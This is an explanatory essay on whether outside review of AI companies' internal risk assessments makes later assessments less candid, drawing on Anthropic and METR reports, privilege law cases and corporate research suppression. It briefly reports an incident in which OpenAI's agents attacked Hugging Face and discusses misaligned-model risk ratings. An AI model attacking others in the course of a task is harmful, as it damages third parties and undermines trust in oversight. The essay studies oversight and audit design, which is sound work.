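# Does showing internal risk assessments to outside auditors make later assessments less candid?

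## What candour means in a risk assessment, and who outside the company reads it

An internal risk assessment is an organisation's own written judgement of what could go wrong in its work, how likely and how serious each failure would be, and how well its safeguards protect against it. Candour here means how fully and plainly the people writing an assessment state what they know, suspect and disagree about. Banks, hospitals, airlines and government departments have written risk assessments for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now write them too, and since at least 2025 some of these companies have let outside reviewers (auditors, evaluators and others whom the company does not employ) read versions that the public never sees. The case for outside review is that a company may judge its own work too generously. The worry is that people who expect an outsider to read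 an assessment will write the next one more guardedly, leaving the reviewer with a document of little use. This loss of candour is known as a chilling effect.

Suppose a safety team writes in March that a filter against biological-weapons requests may be failing on part of the company's traffic. An outside reviewer reads the passage, questions the team and publishes a critical comment. When the team starts its next assessment in June, one member has a tentative doubt about a different filter. She can write it down as plainly as the team did in March, soften it, wait until she is surer, or mention it to a colleague and leave it out of the document.

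Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published one risk report in February 2026 and another on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its biological-weapons filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

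In May, between the two reports, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of one section of the February report. The unusually frank admission in the next report proves little about the effect of that review. The review covered the automation of AI research, not biological weapons, and Anthropic seems to have learned of the gap only after February, so it would have had something new to admit whoever was reading.

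### Four places where candour can be lost

What an outside reader learns about a hazard depends on the company's decisions about what to investigate, what to write down, how severely to rate the hazard, and what to pass on.

Anthropic left out the contractor platforms at the investigation stage. Nothing suggests that it avoided them on purpose, but a team trying to avoid an awkward finding would have left the same gap. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has been accused of something more deliberate. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore relays reporting by *Wired* that the company had grown reluctant to publish economic research unfavourable to AI, and that at least two researchers left over it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. The research concerned economics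 rather than safety, and the account rests largely on unnamed sources. Still, such guidance could affect which topics researchers choose before they begin writing.

Writing down what a company knows is a separate step, and Anthropic has supplied some unusual evidence about it. The Next Web reports that before publishing its assessment in August, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The resulting review described the draft as largely faithful but flagged one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". People inside the company had known that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, but the draft gave these facts too little room. Anthropic called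 the criticisms fair and printed them.

A risk rating can change without a matching change in the arguments behind it. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", but wrote in the same report that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It cited uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and senior people had argued for both ratings. When the same evidence could support either rating, an author worried about a reader's reaction can choose the milder one to avoid alarm, or the harsher one to avoid blame later. Either choice is less than candid if the author believes the other rating is right.

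What an outside reviewer learns depends on what the company redacts and on what its employees are willing to say. Anthropic redacted in full an incident that the Mythos 5 review had placed among the most informative about how its models behave. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. They allege in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and they warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. One of the three told a reporter for The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that the company had cited his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". Whichever account is right, the dismissals could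 make colleagues more cautious about how fully they answer an evaluator's questions.

Candour can fall at one of these points while another shows no change, or even an apparent improvement. If a team stops looking at contractor platforms, its report holds nothing about them to redact, so the number of redactions falls and a reviewer can truthfully attest that the company removed nothing important. A rating can stay at "very low" through two reports while the authors drop the doubts that used to accompany it. Redactions can also increase because a draft is franker, since authors who trust that someone will black out the sensitive passages may write more of them. Anyone who measures candour by counting redactions could therefore conclude that it rose when it fell, or the reverse.

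### The documents

AI companies produce several kinds of documents about risk. One is a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is an example. A framework contains little to be candid about, but it determines which subjects the later documents must cover.

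A system card accompanies the release of a new model and reports the results of tests on it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that these cards can give little detail about how a company reached those results, and that no standards govern what they include.

Risk reports are broader, covering Anthropic's models together and not only the newest. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. In each report it must describe how the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report where its practice departed from what it described last time, so later readers can compare an earlier report with what the company did. Anthropic states that it intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". In a 2025 pilot, it explained that it had avoided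 the term "safety case" because it was describing the level of risk it saw, not arguing that it had met a predetermined level. This matters for candour because an author who has to show that a risk meets a set level has a reason to argue that it does.

Colleagues inside the company review a risk report for weak reasoning and missing evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, this feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. These reviews are probably blunter than the reports, because their purpose is to find fault. Incident reports, another kind of document, are written after something has gone wrong, as they were after OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

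Formal assessments draw on a much larger body of material. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what an auditor might want to see into structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports, system documentation), operational information (interviews, incident records, test outputs) and technical information (logs, code, model evaluations). A published risk report is written for outsiders from the first draft. If outside review does make people less candid, the effect may be larger in the underlying test notes and chat messages, written by people who expected only colleagues to read them.

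### The readers

"Outsider" covers people with very different powers.

| Reader | How the document reaches them | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The company agrees to share it | Publish a judgement, within the terms of the contract |
| Statutory auditor | A law obliges the company to open its files | Give, qualify or refuse a formal opinion |
| Regulator | The company must file it, or the regulator demands it | Order changes, impose fines |
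| Inquiry | By request, or by compulsion where the inquiry has that power | Question witnesses, publish findings, assign blame |
| Opponent in court | By court-supervised disclosure | Use it to prove what the company knew, and win damages |
| Public | By publication or leak | Criticise, stop buying, press for new laws |

An evaluator can use the sentence "this filter may be failing" as a lead, while someone suing the company can use it as proof that the company knew about the problem. Much of the disagreement over disclosure is about which of these readers an author has in mind when writing.

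An author cannot assume that a document will stay with its first reader. Privilege, the legal right to keep a document such as a lawyer's advice out of court proceedings, can lapse once the holder shows the document to an outsider, which lawyers call waiver. A company that shares privileged analysis with a friendly evaluator may therefore end up having to disclose it to an opponent in court. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic reserves the right to withhold text even from its external reviewers if sharing it would endanger "our legal right to treat it as confidential", though it expects such cases to be uncommon. The prospect of a lawsuit can thus limit what external reviewers see, even if no one ever sues.

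Publication can also lead outsiders to ask about internal warnings. In 2026 Anthropic answered questions from Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, about three security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from Casar's office listed what the company had failed to answer fully. It asked what the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an event beforehand. A frank warning in an old internal assessment would answer the last question, which shows why candour is difficult for people who write assessments.

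Some proposals specify in advance who should receive what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would give full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) offers a template for the reports on internal use that frameworks in California, New York and the European Union call for. The template's indicators of insider threat are mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

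As of late 2026, the public gets system cards and redacted risk reports. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff and gives outside evaluators different levels of access depending on their standing. Since October, six METR employees have had access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes their access as much narrower. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information for a pilot in the spring. Nearly all of these readers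 have access by contract. In September, NPR found no law requiring AI companies to submit to third-party evaluation, so the AI industry still mostly lacks the statutory auditor listed in the table.

The kind of access has changed too. Outside evaluators used to test models mostly through external interfaces, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, but an embedded evaluator gets something like an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. The worry about candour becomes serious with embedded evaluators, because someone who only tests a model reads none of the company's private writing and is unlikely to make it less candid.

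### Why the effect is hard to measure

Someone who has only the risk report can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is complete, because it doesn't show what its author left out. A favourable verdict therefore has to assume that the company didn't omit the worst findings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) makes this assumption openly, saying that the August report improved his view of the company "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about public information in general, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

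Comparing companies that share their risk assessments with companies that don't tells us little about the effect of sharing, because the ones that share may have been more candid to begin with. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which any participant could leave silently before approving the release of its non-public information. A company with something bad to hide could have left, making the remaining sample look more candid than the industry is. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment, so some of what looks like a company's reticence may be the reviewer's.

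Following one company over time avoids that problem, but other things also change between reports. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's models grew more capable, several incidents became public, and the company revised its policy more than once. Any of these changes could have made the August report more or less candid, even without an outside reader.

Good evidence would follow the same authors before and after a change in who reads them, and set them beside authors whose readers stayed the same. Imagine two safety teams, each of which knows of ten weak safeguards and writes down eight. A new rule then opens one team's assessments to an outside reviewer. The next year that team writes down six of ten, while the other team, with its old readers, writes down seven. The estimate is the first team's change minus the second's:

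(6 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −1

The team with the new reader listed two fewer weaknesses, but it would probably have dropped one of them anyway, so the reader accounts for a loss of one weakness in ten. This holds only if the two teams' counts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is safer if someone outside the company, such as a court or legislature, chose when the change happened, because a company that chooses for itself may open its files when it has least to hide. New penalties should not begin at the same time, or the comparison cannot separate their effect from the reader's.

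It is harder to establish what the authors knew, because that requires a source other than the assessment, such as an accident investigation, confidential interviews or an anonymous survey. Anthropic took a step in that direction by using Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal record, although Mythos 5 is the company's own product and the exercise took 24 minutes. Even a longer comparison could miss a loss of candour, because staff who come to expect searches of their chat channels may write less there too. The record would then shrink along with the report, and the gap between them would stay the same.

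AI companies can meet few of these conditions so far. There are only a handful of these companies, their regular risk reports began in 2026, and they invited most of their outside readers. Governments, banks and hospitals have longer records of such assessments, and in some cases the people who wrote them had no say in who would read them.

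## The case that disclosure makes later assessments less frank

The argument is that disclosure can make even honest people less candid. A safety engineer who wants a hazard fixed may still write about it less frankly once she expects people other than her colleagues to read her assessment. British ministers have made this argument against publishing government risk registers, and American judges have accepted or rejected versions of it since the 1940s.

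### How an author becomes guarded

Suppose an engineer writes in a risk assessment that a filter may be failing. A colleague would read this as a request for help. But she can also picture a lawyer reading it to a jury two years later, after someone has got past the filter, and using the date to show that the company already knew about the problem. Even if the outside auditor is sympathetic, the engineer has to consider who else might see the document, because the most hostile reader could do the most damage.

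An assessor who expects outside auditors to read her report first softens the wording. She changes "may be failing" to "would benefit from further validation" and lowers a rating from high to medium. Colleagues who sat through the tests can tell what she means, but a board member who sees only the ratings can't, and neither can the engineer who takes over the work next year.

If softer wording still seems risky, people can share their frank views in conversation instead of writing them down. Judges have long expected this. The Supreme Court warned in 1947 that if opponents could obtain lawyers' notes, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The D.C. Circuit quoted that warning in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (2010), a dispute over papers that a company had shown to its auditor. A conversation reaches only the people in the room, and a year later they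 may disagree about what they decided.

An article in the National Law Review describes marine employers who involve lawyers in drafting root-cause analyses (studies of why an accident happened), sometimes to try to make them legally privileged. It advises employers to learn which analyses they might have to hand over, and which parts a trial court might admit as evidence, so that they can draft them accordingly. This is fairly direct evidence that people write these analyses with a possible trial in mind. But the article adds that refusing to do the analyses is typically not an option, because they are too valuable in keeping workers safe.

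The last step is to stop commissioning studies, since no court can order a company to hand over a study it never ran. *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, quotes a federal court that predicted "some cramping of the investigative process", because an institution has much less reason to investigate itself if others may use the results against it. The marine employers suggest that this step is rarer than the earlier ones, at least where the organisation needs the study for its own operations.

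If the argument is right, people inside the organisation lose as much as the outside reviewer does. The reviewer and the chief executive who has to decide whether to release the model would both get the complete assessment, but it would be less frank. Writers could also become less frank in assessments that no outsider ever reads, because they seldom know in advance which ones someone will ask for.

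Critics of industry describe much the same behaviour but explain it differently. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to list ways AI companies could obstruct knowledge of risk. Companies could influence what research is done, control who sees it, shape how far others trust it, and avoid acknowledging its findings. On this account, companies hide evidence because they can, rather than because they fear exposure, as the chilling account holds. The two explanations imply opposite remedies, and Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include both expanding legal privileges and limiting confidentiality protections.

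### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows when fear of exposure would change what an author writes. The numbers here are invented. Let *B* be the benefit of a frank rating, for instance the value of getting the filter repaired. Let *p* be the chance that someone uses the rating against the organisation, and *C* the cost if that happens. The author is frank if

*B* > *p* × *C*

With *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, a 2% chance of hostile use gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2. That is less than 10, so she writes frankly. If a new disclosure rule raises the chance to 30%, the expected loss rises to 30 and she stops writing frankly. Her choice changes when *p* passes *B*/*C*, which is 10% here.

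Besides being frank or staying silent, the engineer could soften her wording. Suppose a softened rating brings a benefit of only 6, because some readers miss the point, and does only 15 in harm if an opponent obtains it, because it proves less. Her expected gain from each choice is then as follows.

| Chance of hostile use | Frank rating | Softened rating | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
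| 7% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 30% | −20.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −40.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

At 7%, she is still better off giving a frank rating than writing nothing, but softening the rating is better still. She starts to soften at a little under 5% and stops writing only above 40%. If real authors behave at all like this, a moderate increase in exposure would make a company's assessments blander without reducing their number, so counting assessments would not reveal the chilling effect.

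A confidential evaluator who raises the chance of hostile use from 2% to 3% changes nothing in the table. The case against disclosure therefore depends on how much a particular reader adds to *p*, which is largely a matter of whether the document can get from a friendly reader to a hostile one.

*B* and *C* may also fall on different people. The company gains most from the repaired filter, but the engineer would have to explain her sentence under oath. She may keep quiet even when frankness would benefit the company as a whole.

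### The self-critical analysis privilege

American judges have had to decide whether this argument justifies keeping documents out of court. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The self-critical analysis privilege is a proposed exception for an organisation's candid reviews of its own conduct. It dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

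The plaintiff asked for the minutes of any hospital committee that had discussed the death. Such committees met at least monthly to review selected deaths, infections, complications and errors in diagnosis, and the doctors on them understood that their discussions were confidential. Judge Corcoran refused the request. He wrote that constructive criticism "cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension" that a doctor's suggestion will be used to denounce a colleague in court, and that discovery would end the deliberations. A plaintiff who showed exceptional need could still obtain the minutes.

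Corcoran's prediction may well be correct, but he had little evidence for it. He mentioned testimony from only one doctor and cited no hospital where opening the minutes had silenced a committee. His own account of the committees also makes the prediction look too strong. Hospitals held these meetings because an accrediting commission expected them to, and a hospital that stopped would have risked its accreditation. It seems more likely that the doctors would have kept meeting but said less.

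Twenty-two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected the argument for the minutes of a ship's safety committee. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship in Hawaii, injured his back when he slipped on oil that he said had leaked from a defective mooring fitting. He sued and asked for the committee's minutes from roughly the preceding year. The company produced heavily redacted extracts from four meetings, which mentioned the leak, and claimed the privilege for everything else. A magistrate upheld the claim. Two of the ship's officers then relied on his order in refusing to say who had known what about the leak, and Dowling lost before the jury. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes.

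The judges' main reason was that companies have their own motives for reviewing safety, since unsafe conditions lead to lawsuits and a reputation for danger drives away customers and good employees. They therefore expected that routine reviews would "rarely, if ever, be curtailed" because an opponent might obtain them. They thought it perverse to assume that fear of a lawsuit would inhibit assessments that prevent lawsuits. They also doubted that companies usually kept such reviews secret, since there would be little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then hiding it. Finally, they considered the value of the minutes to an injured person, who has to show what the company knew, whether it thought the condition dangerous, and what it did.

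In the illustration's terms, the judges were saying that *B* is large, because it includes every lawsuit that a repair prevents. This is a good answer for hazards that the company fixes, but a weaker one for hazards that it knowingly leaves unfixed, because then the frank warning prevents no accident and later proves that the company knew of the danger. The judges noted that carmakers kept conducting safety reviews even after Ford had to pay enormous punitive damages in a jury case involving an internal memorandum on the cost and feasibility of a safety change. That is reasonable evidence that exposure did not stop the reviews, but it does not show whether engineers wrote them as plainly as before.

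In an AI company's risk report, an honest description of the risk left after safeguards is a written record of a danger the company has chosen to accept.

The decision did not cover some documents. The judges accepted that demanding disclosure is more likely to reduce candour in an investigation after an accident than in a routine review before one. They also accepted that it may be unfair to make a company hand over a damning assessment of itself that the government had forced it to write. An AI company could use the first point to protect incident reports and the second to protect assessments that new laws require. Neither point would do much to keep these documents from a regulator, since an appeals court refused in 1980 to apply the privilege against a government agency.

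American courts have not settled on a rule since then. According to the Ninth Circuit, as of 1992 neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had definitively accepted or rejected the privilege, and each had refused it on narrow grounds in the case before it. Trial courts that consider the privilege generally ask whether the document is a critical self-analysis, whether the public has a strong interest in the flow of such information, whether discovery would reduce that flow, and whether the organisation expected the document to stay confidential and kept it that way.

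Rulings on the privilege vary even within one court. In *Spencer Savings Bank, SLA v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that the privilege did not exist under federal common law. Nine years later, Olinsky (2007) reports, another magistrate judge of that court applied it to a report by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. That report, which helped a drug company comply with federal marketing rules, was much closer to an AI audit. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2014) noted that most courts have found the privilege quite limited. Legislatures have given firmer protection to some reviews in medicine and aviation, but an engineer at an AI company could not safely rely on the judge-made version. For her, *p* is not much lower than it would be without the privilege.

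### How a document reaches a hostile reader

An organisation that cannot count on this privilege may turn to two better-established protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because a lawsuit is expected, including a lawyer's notes and opinions. Waiver can end either protection, but the rules for waiver differ between the two.

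Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection. It exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, and courts reason that a client willing to tell a third party would probably have told the lawyer even without the privilege. Voluntary disclosure to almost any outsider therefore ends it. Work-product protection exists to stop one side in a lawsuit from benefiting from the other's preparation. Showing the material to a neutral outsider does not threaten that purpose, so the protection ends only if the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one.

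The *Deloitte* case tested the difference. In a tax dispute with Dow Chemical over two partnerships, the US government wanted papers held by Dow's auditor, Deloitte. Two of the papers set out Dow's own analysis of the tax questions, one by an accountant and a lawyer on its staff and the other by outside counsel. Dow had not been eager to share them, but Deloitte had made clear that it would not give Dow's accounts an unqualified opinion without them. The government argued that Dow had lost its legal protection for the papers by giving them to Deloitte.

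The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Deloitte could criticise Dow's accounts, but it was not Dow's opponent in a tax case, and its professional code barred it from disclosing a client's confidential information without consent. The judges also noted that auditors can in effect compel disclosure, and that treating such disclosure as waiver might discourage companies from seeking legal advice and sharing it candidly with their auditors. They sent the case back so that the trial judge could read a third document, Deloitte's own memorandum of a meeting with Dow and its lawyers, and decide how much of it deserved protection.

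An AI company could take some comfort from this decision, but the auditor's promise of secrecy has to be firm. The D.C. Circuit recalled earlier cases in which courts found it too weak to promise confidentiality "to the extent possible" or merely to give notice before releasing documents. Protection also depends on who the auditor is. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a defence contractor, lost its protection for expense reports after giving them to the Defense Department's audit agency, because the department was its most likely opponent in any dispute over expenses. A private evaluator under a strict contract would resemble Deloitte, although AI evaluators often want to publish and have no long-established professional code like the accountants'. A government body with ties to a regulator would be more like the Defense Department's auditors.

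Waiver also matters only if a document was legally protected to begin with. When an engineer writes to her manager about a weak filter, she is not asking for legal advice, and a remote prospect of litigation does not turn her note into work product. Someone suing the company could probably demand the note whether or not an evaluator had seen it. Sharing the note may make it easier for that person to learn that it exists, but does not change its legal status.

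Even so, the risk of waiver can make the earlier self-censorship worse. Once authors take their frank discussion to lawyers, the company holds two accounts of the same hazard, a mild one in the risk assessment and a blunt one in the legal file. Showing the evaluator the blunt account could waive the privilege, so the company has reason to withhold it, as Anthropic's policy allows. The evaluator then reads only the mild account, which the company can share with little risk.

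### Why most courts refuse selective waiver

Companies have proposed a rule, which lawyers call selective waiver, that would let them show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The leading case is the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1977), which the full court reheard in 1978. Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate allegations of corporate wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, subpoenaed the firm's report, and Diversified handed it over, apparently without a promise of confidentiality, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege*. A copper buyer then sued, alleging that Diversified had bribed the buyer's employees to accept tons of inferior copper, and asked for the same report.

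The full court held that Diversified had waived its privilege only with respect to the SEC. The judges feared that a stricter rule would deter companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them. This concern is the final step of the chilling argument, applied to lawyers' reports.

Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider the question has disagreed. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) arose from a long dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer took documents from the files of Marc Toberoff, a producer and attorney working with the heirs of Superman's creators, and sent them to DC Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. They subpoenaed the documents and promised in a letter not to give them to private parties unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff handed them over unredacted, and DC Comics immediately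 argued that he had lost whatever privilege remained.

The Ninth Circuit agreed with DC Comics. The judges reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage frank talk between clients and lawyers, whereas selective waiver would only encourage cooperation with the government. The prosecutors' letter did not change the result, since a promise made after the advice could not have made anyone franker when giving or seeking it. Congress had also considered protecting disclosures to the government and had mostly declined.

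The judges also claimed that the fear behind *Diversified* had proved unfounded, because companies had kept hiring outside investigators and cooperating with the government without any rule of selective waiver. This is better evidence than either side offered about hospital committees or ship safety minutes, because it concerns what companies did over three decades. It counts against the prediction that investigations would stop, but it does not show whether the investigators' reports became more guarded, which a court would have trouble finding out.

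When an agency asks a company for privileged material, the company may seem uncooperative if it refuses, but may give evidence to people who want damages if it agrees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) calls this an apparent no-win dilemma. The SEC proposed a rule to limit the waiver but withdrew it in 2003. According to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter, the SEC still kept asking companies for the results of internal investigations, and private plaintiffs kept demanding the same material.

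### Meta's research on harm to its users

The closest thing to a test of this argument among technology companies happened at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including research by Meta's staff suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Congress then held hearings, and Meta argued that the press had misrepresented the findings.

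In a joint statement to Congress, made public in September 2025, a group of current and former Meta employees claimed that after the leak the company had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto internal research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. They said Meta had advised researchers to describe findings in vaguer terms and to involve lawyers in sensitive studies so that attorney-client privilege would cover the communications. Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young users.

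The allegations closely match the mechanism, including the softened wording and the use of lawyers. Meta's figure of 180 approved studies, if accurate, is good evidence against the charge that it stopped doing research, but it does little to answer the charge that lawyers shaped what the researchers wrote, because a company can approve 180 studies and edit all of them. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the drafts.

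Even if the employees are right, the case bears only indirectly on outside review of risk assessments. Haugen's disclosure was a leak, so Meta had no say in which documents left the company, who read them or how they were used. Meta also faced more lawsuits in the following years, including suits by dozens of American states over harm to young users, and these would give it reason to be careful about its research even without a leak. Showing a study to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement exposes a company to much less risk, as long as the agreement would hold up if a plaintiff demanded the study.

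## The case that outside reading keeps assessments frank

Meta's own lawyers allegedly edited its research. Supporters of outside review could cite this as a reason for more of it, since it suggests that a company can water down its research even when no outside auditor is involved. They could also argue that a reviewer with enough access can catch an author who understates a risk.

### Pressure inside the company

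An engineer who writes only for colleagues still has to think about her manager, who may have promised a release date, and about executives who will lose sales if the release slips. Nobody needs to order her to lower a rating, because she knows that "high", unlike "medium", will mean another month of tests and perhaps a reputation for being difficult.

The earlier calculation, which weighed *B* = 10 against *p* × *C*, did not include the harm that frankness can do to the engineer inside the company. Suppose that harm is *K* = 15. Because 15 is more than 10, she leaves the warning out even under complete secrecy, when *p* is zero.

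Managers can use all the practices that Ezell and Bucknall list with no outsider watching. Histories of such practices come mostly from documents that lawsuits have forced into the open. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) presents an AI tool for searching archives of these documents and uses it to trace, among other things, what the chemical company ICI knew about its weedkiller paraquat.

People who swallow paraquat often die, and there is still no antidote. In 1968 ICI considered adding an emetic, a drug that causes vomiting, to the product. Its own scientists were blunt. The chemist Nigel Wright wrote that even the most powerful emetic would not act "in time to prevent the absorption of paraquat after swallowing a lethal dose". In 1971 another ICI scientist, P. F. C. Bayliss, judged one candidate "not suitable" because it worked only after the body had absorbed more than a toxic dose.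 ICI chose that drug in 1976. According to Akselrad and Proctor, ICI and its successor Syngenta later sold the emetic as a safety feature.

Syngenta later tried to influence the research too. In 2001 independent researchers found Parkinson's-like symptoms in mice injected with paraquat, and Syngenta formed a team to plan what it called a "scientific influencing strategy". According to a confidential 2009 slide deck, scientists the company had consulted saw no link between paraquat and Parkinson's, and a publication to that effect would appear in 2010. Akselrad and Proctor report that one of the scientists who guided this consultation published such a paper that year without disclosing his work for Syngenta.

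The emetic case supports outside reading, but it is better evidence that companies disregard frank assessments in private than that private assessments are guarded. Wright and Bayliss wrote frankly in papers they probably did not expect outsiders to read, as the chilling argument predicts. ICI could ignore them because nobody outside the company knew what they had written. A reviewer in 1976 could have compared Bayliss's judgement with the company's safety claims.

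Lawsuits can expose this sort of conduct, but slowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that litigation eventually revealed what the tobacco companies knew, but that public health suffered devastating consequences in the meantime.

### What a reviewer can catch

An outside reviewer makes understatement risky. If she can compare the report with the test results, messages and minutes behind it, an author who called a failing filter sound may have to explain the difference. Let *q* be the chance that someone finds the understatement, and *D* what that costs the author. Leaving internal pressure aside, a frank rating is worth *B* − *pC* to the author and leaving the hazard out is worth −*qD*, so she is frank if

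*B* + *q* × *D* > *p* × *C*

At a 30% chance of hostile use, the engineer in the earlier example stopped being frank. Suppose that *q* = 0.25 and *D* = 100. The left side becomes 10 + 25 = 35, which is more than the expected loss of 30, so she writes frankly again. Detection does not have to be likely, since any chance above 20% is enough with these numbers, and any chance above 10% would be enough if *D* were 200.

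When the same comparison includes internal pressure, outside reading can make the engineer franker than secrecy would. With *K* = 15 back on the right-hand side and only a 2% chance of hostile use, the total penalty for frankness is 17. The left side is 10 without a reviewer, so she leaves the hazard out, but it rises to 35 with one, so she reports it.

The effect disappears if the reviewer sees only the finished report, because she has nothing to compare it with. *q* falls to nearly zero, and at a 30% chance of hostile use the engineer again weighs 10 against 30. The same happens if the engineer mentioned her doubt to a colleague and neither wrote it down.

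Softened wording is harder to deal with than omission. The table shows the engineer's expected gain from each choice, assuming a 30% chance of hostile use and a loss of 100 for her if there is discovery. It uses the earlier figures for a softened rating, a benefit of 6 and a harm of 15.

| What the reviewer finds | Frank rating | Softened rating | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
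| 25% of softened ratings, 25% of omissions | −20.0 | −23.5 | −25.0 |
| 10% of softened ratings, 25% of omissions | −20.0 | −8.5 | −25.0 |

Frankness is slightly better for the engineer if the reviewer catches softened wording as often as omissions, but the engineer will soften if she catches it only one time in ten. The lower rate is probably more realistic, since an author can defend "would benefit from further validation" as a fair reading of mixed results.

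Every figure in the lower two rows is negative, which creates a further problem. Once the engineer has found the weak filter, she loses whatever she does, so she would have been better off not testing it. At a 2% chance of hostile use, a frank rating is worth 8, so she gains by testing the filter and reporting what she finds. Detection therefore works best when the reviewer has broad access and very few other people do.

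A frank record may also do less harm in court than the example suggests, at least for a careful company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that developers would gain protection from lawsuits if their safety practices were public and independently verified, while those with suspect practices would be the most exposed. But that prediction would do little to reassure an engineer describing a danger her company has decided to accept.

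### How much the reviewer has to see

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving outside reviewers deep access to AI companies. They argue that publishing more cannot replace this access, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. Their auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would need access to model internals, training processes, records of how computing power is allocated, governance records and staff. They would also examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, since a sound test of one component reveals little about how the organisation makes decisions.

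Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on company statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. In the terms of the example, *q* rises with each level. But Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so nobody can yet carry out the audit that would make understatement riskiest for a company.

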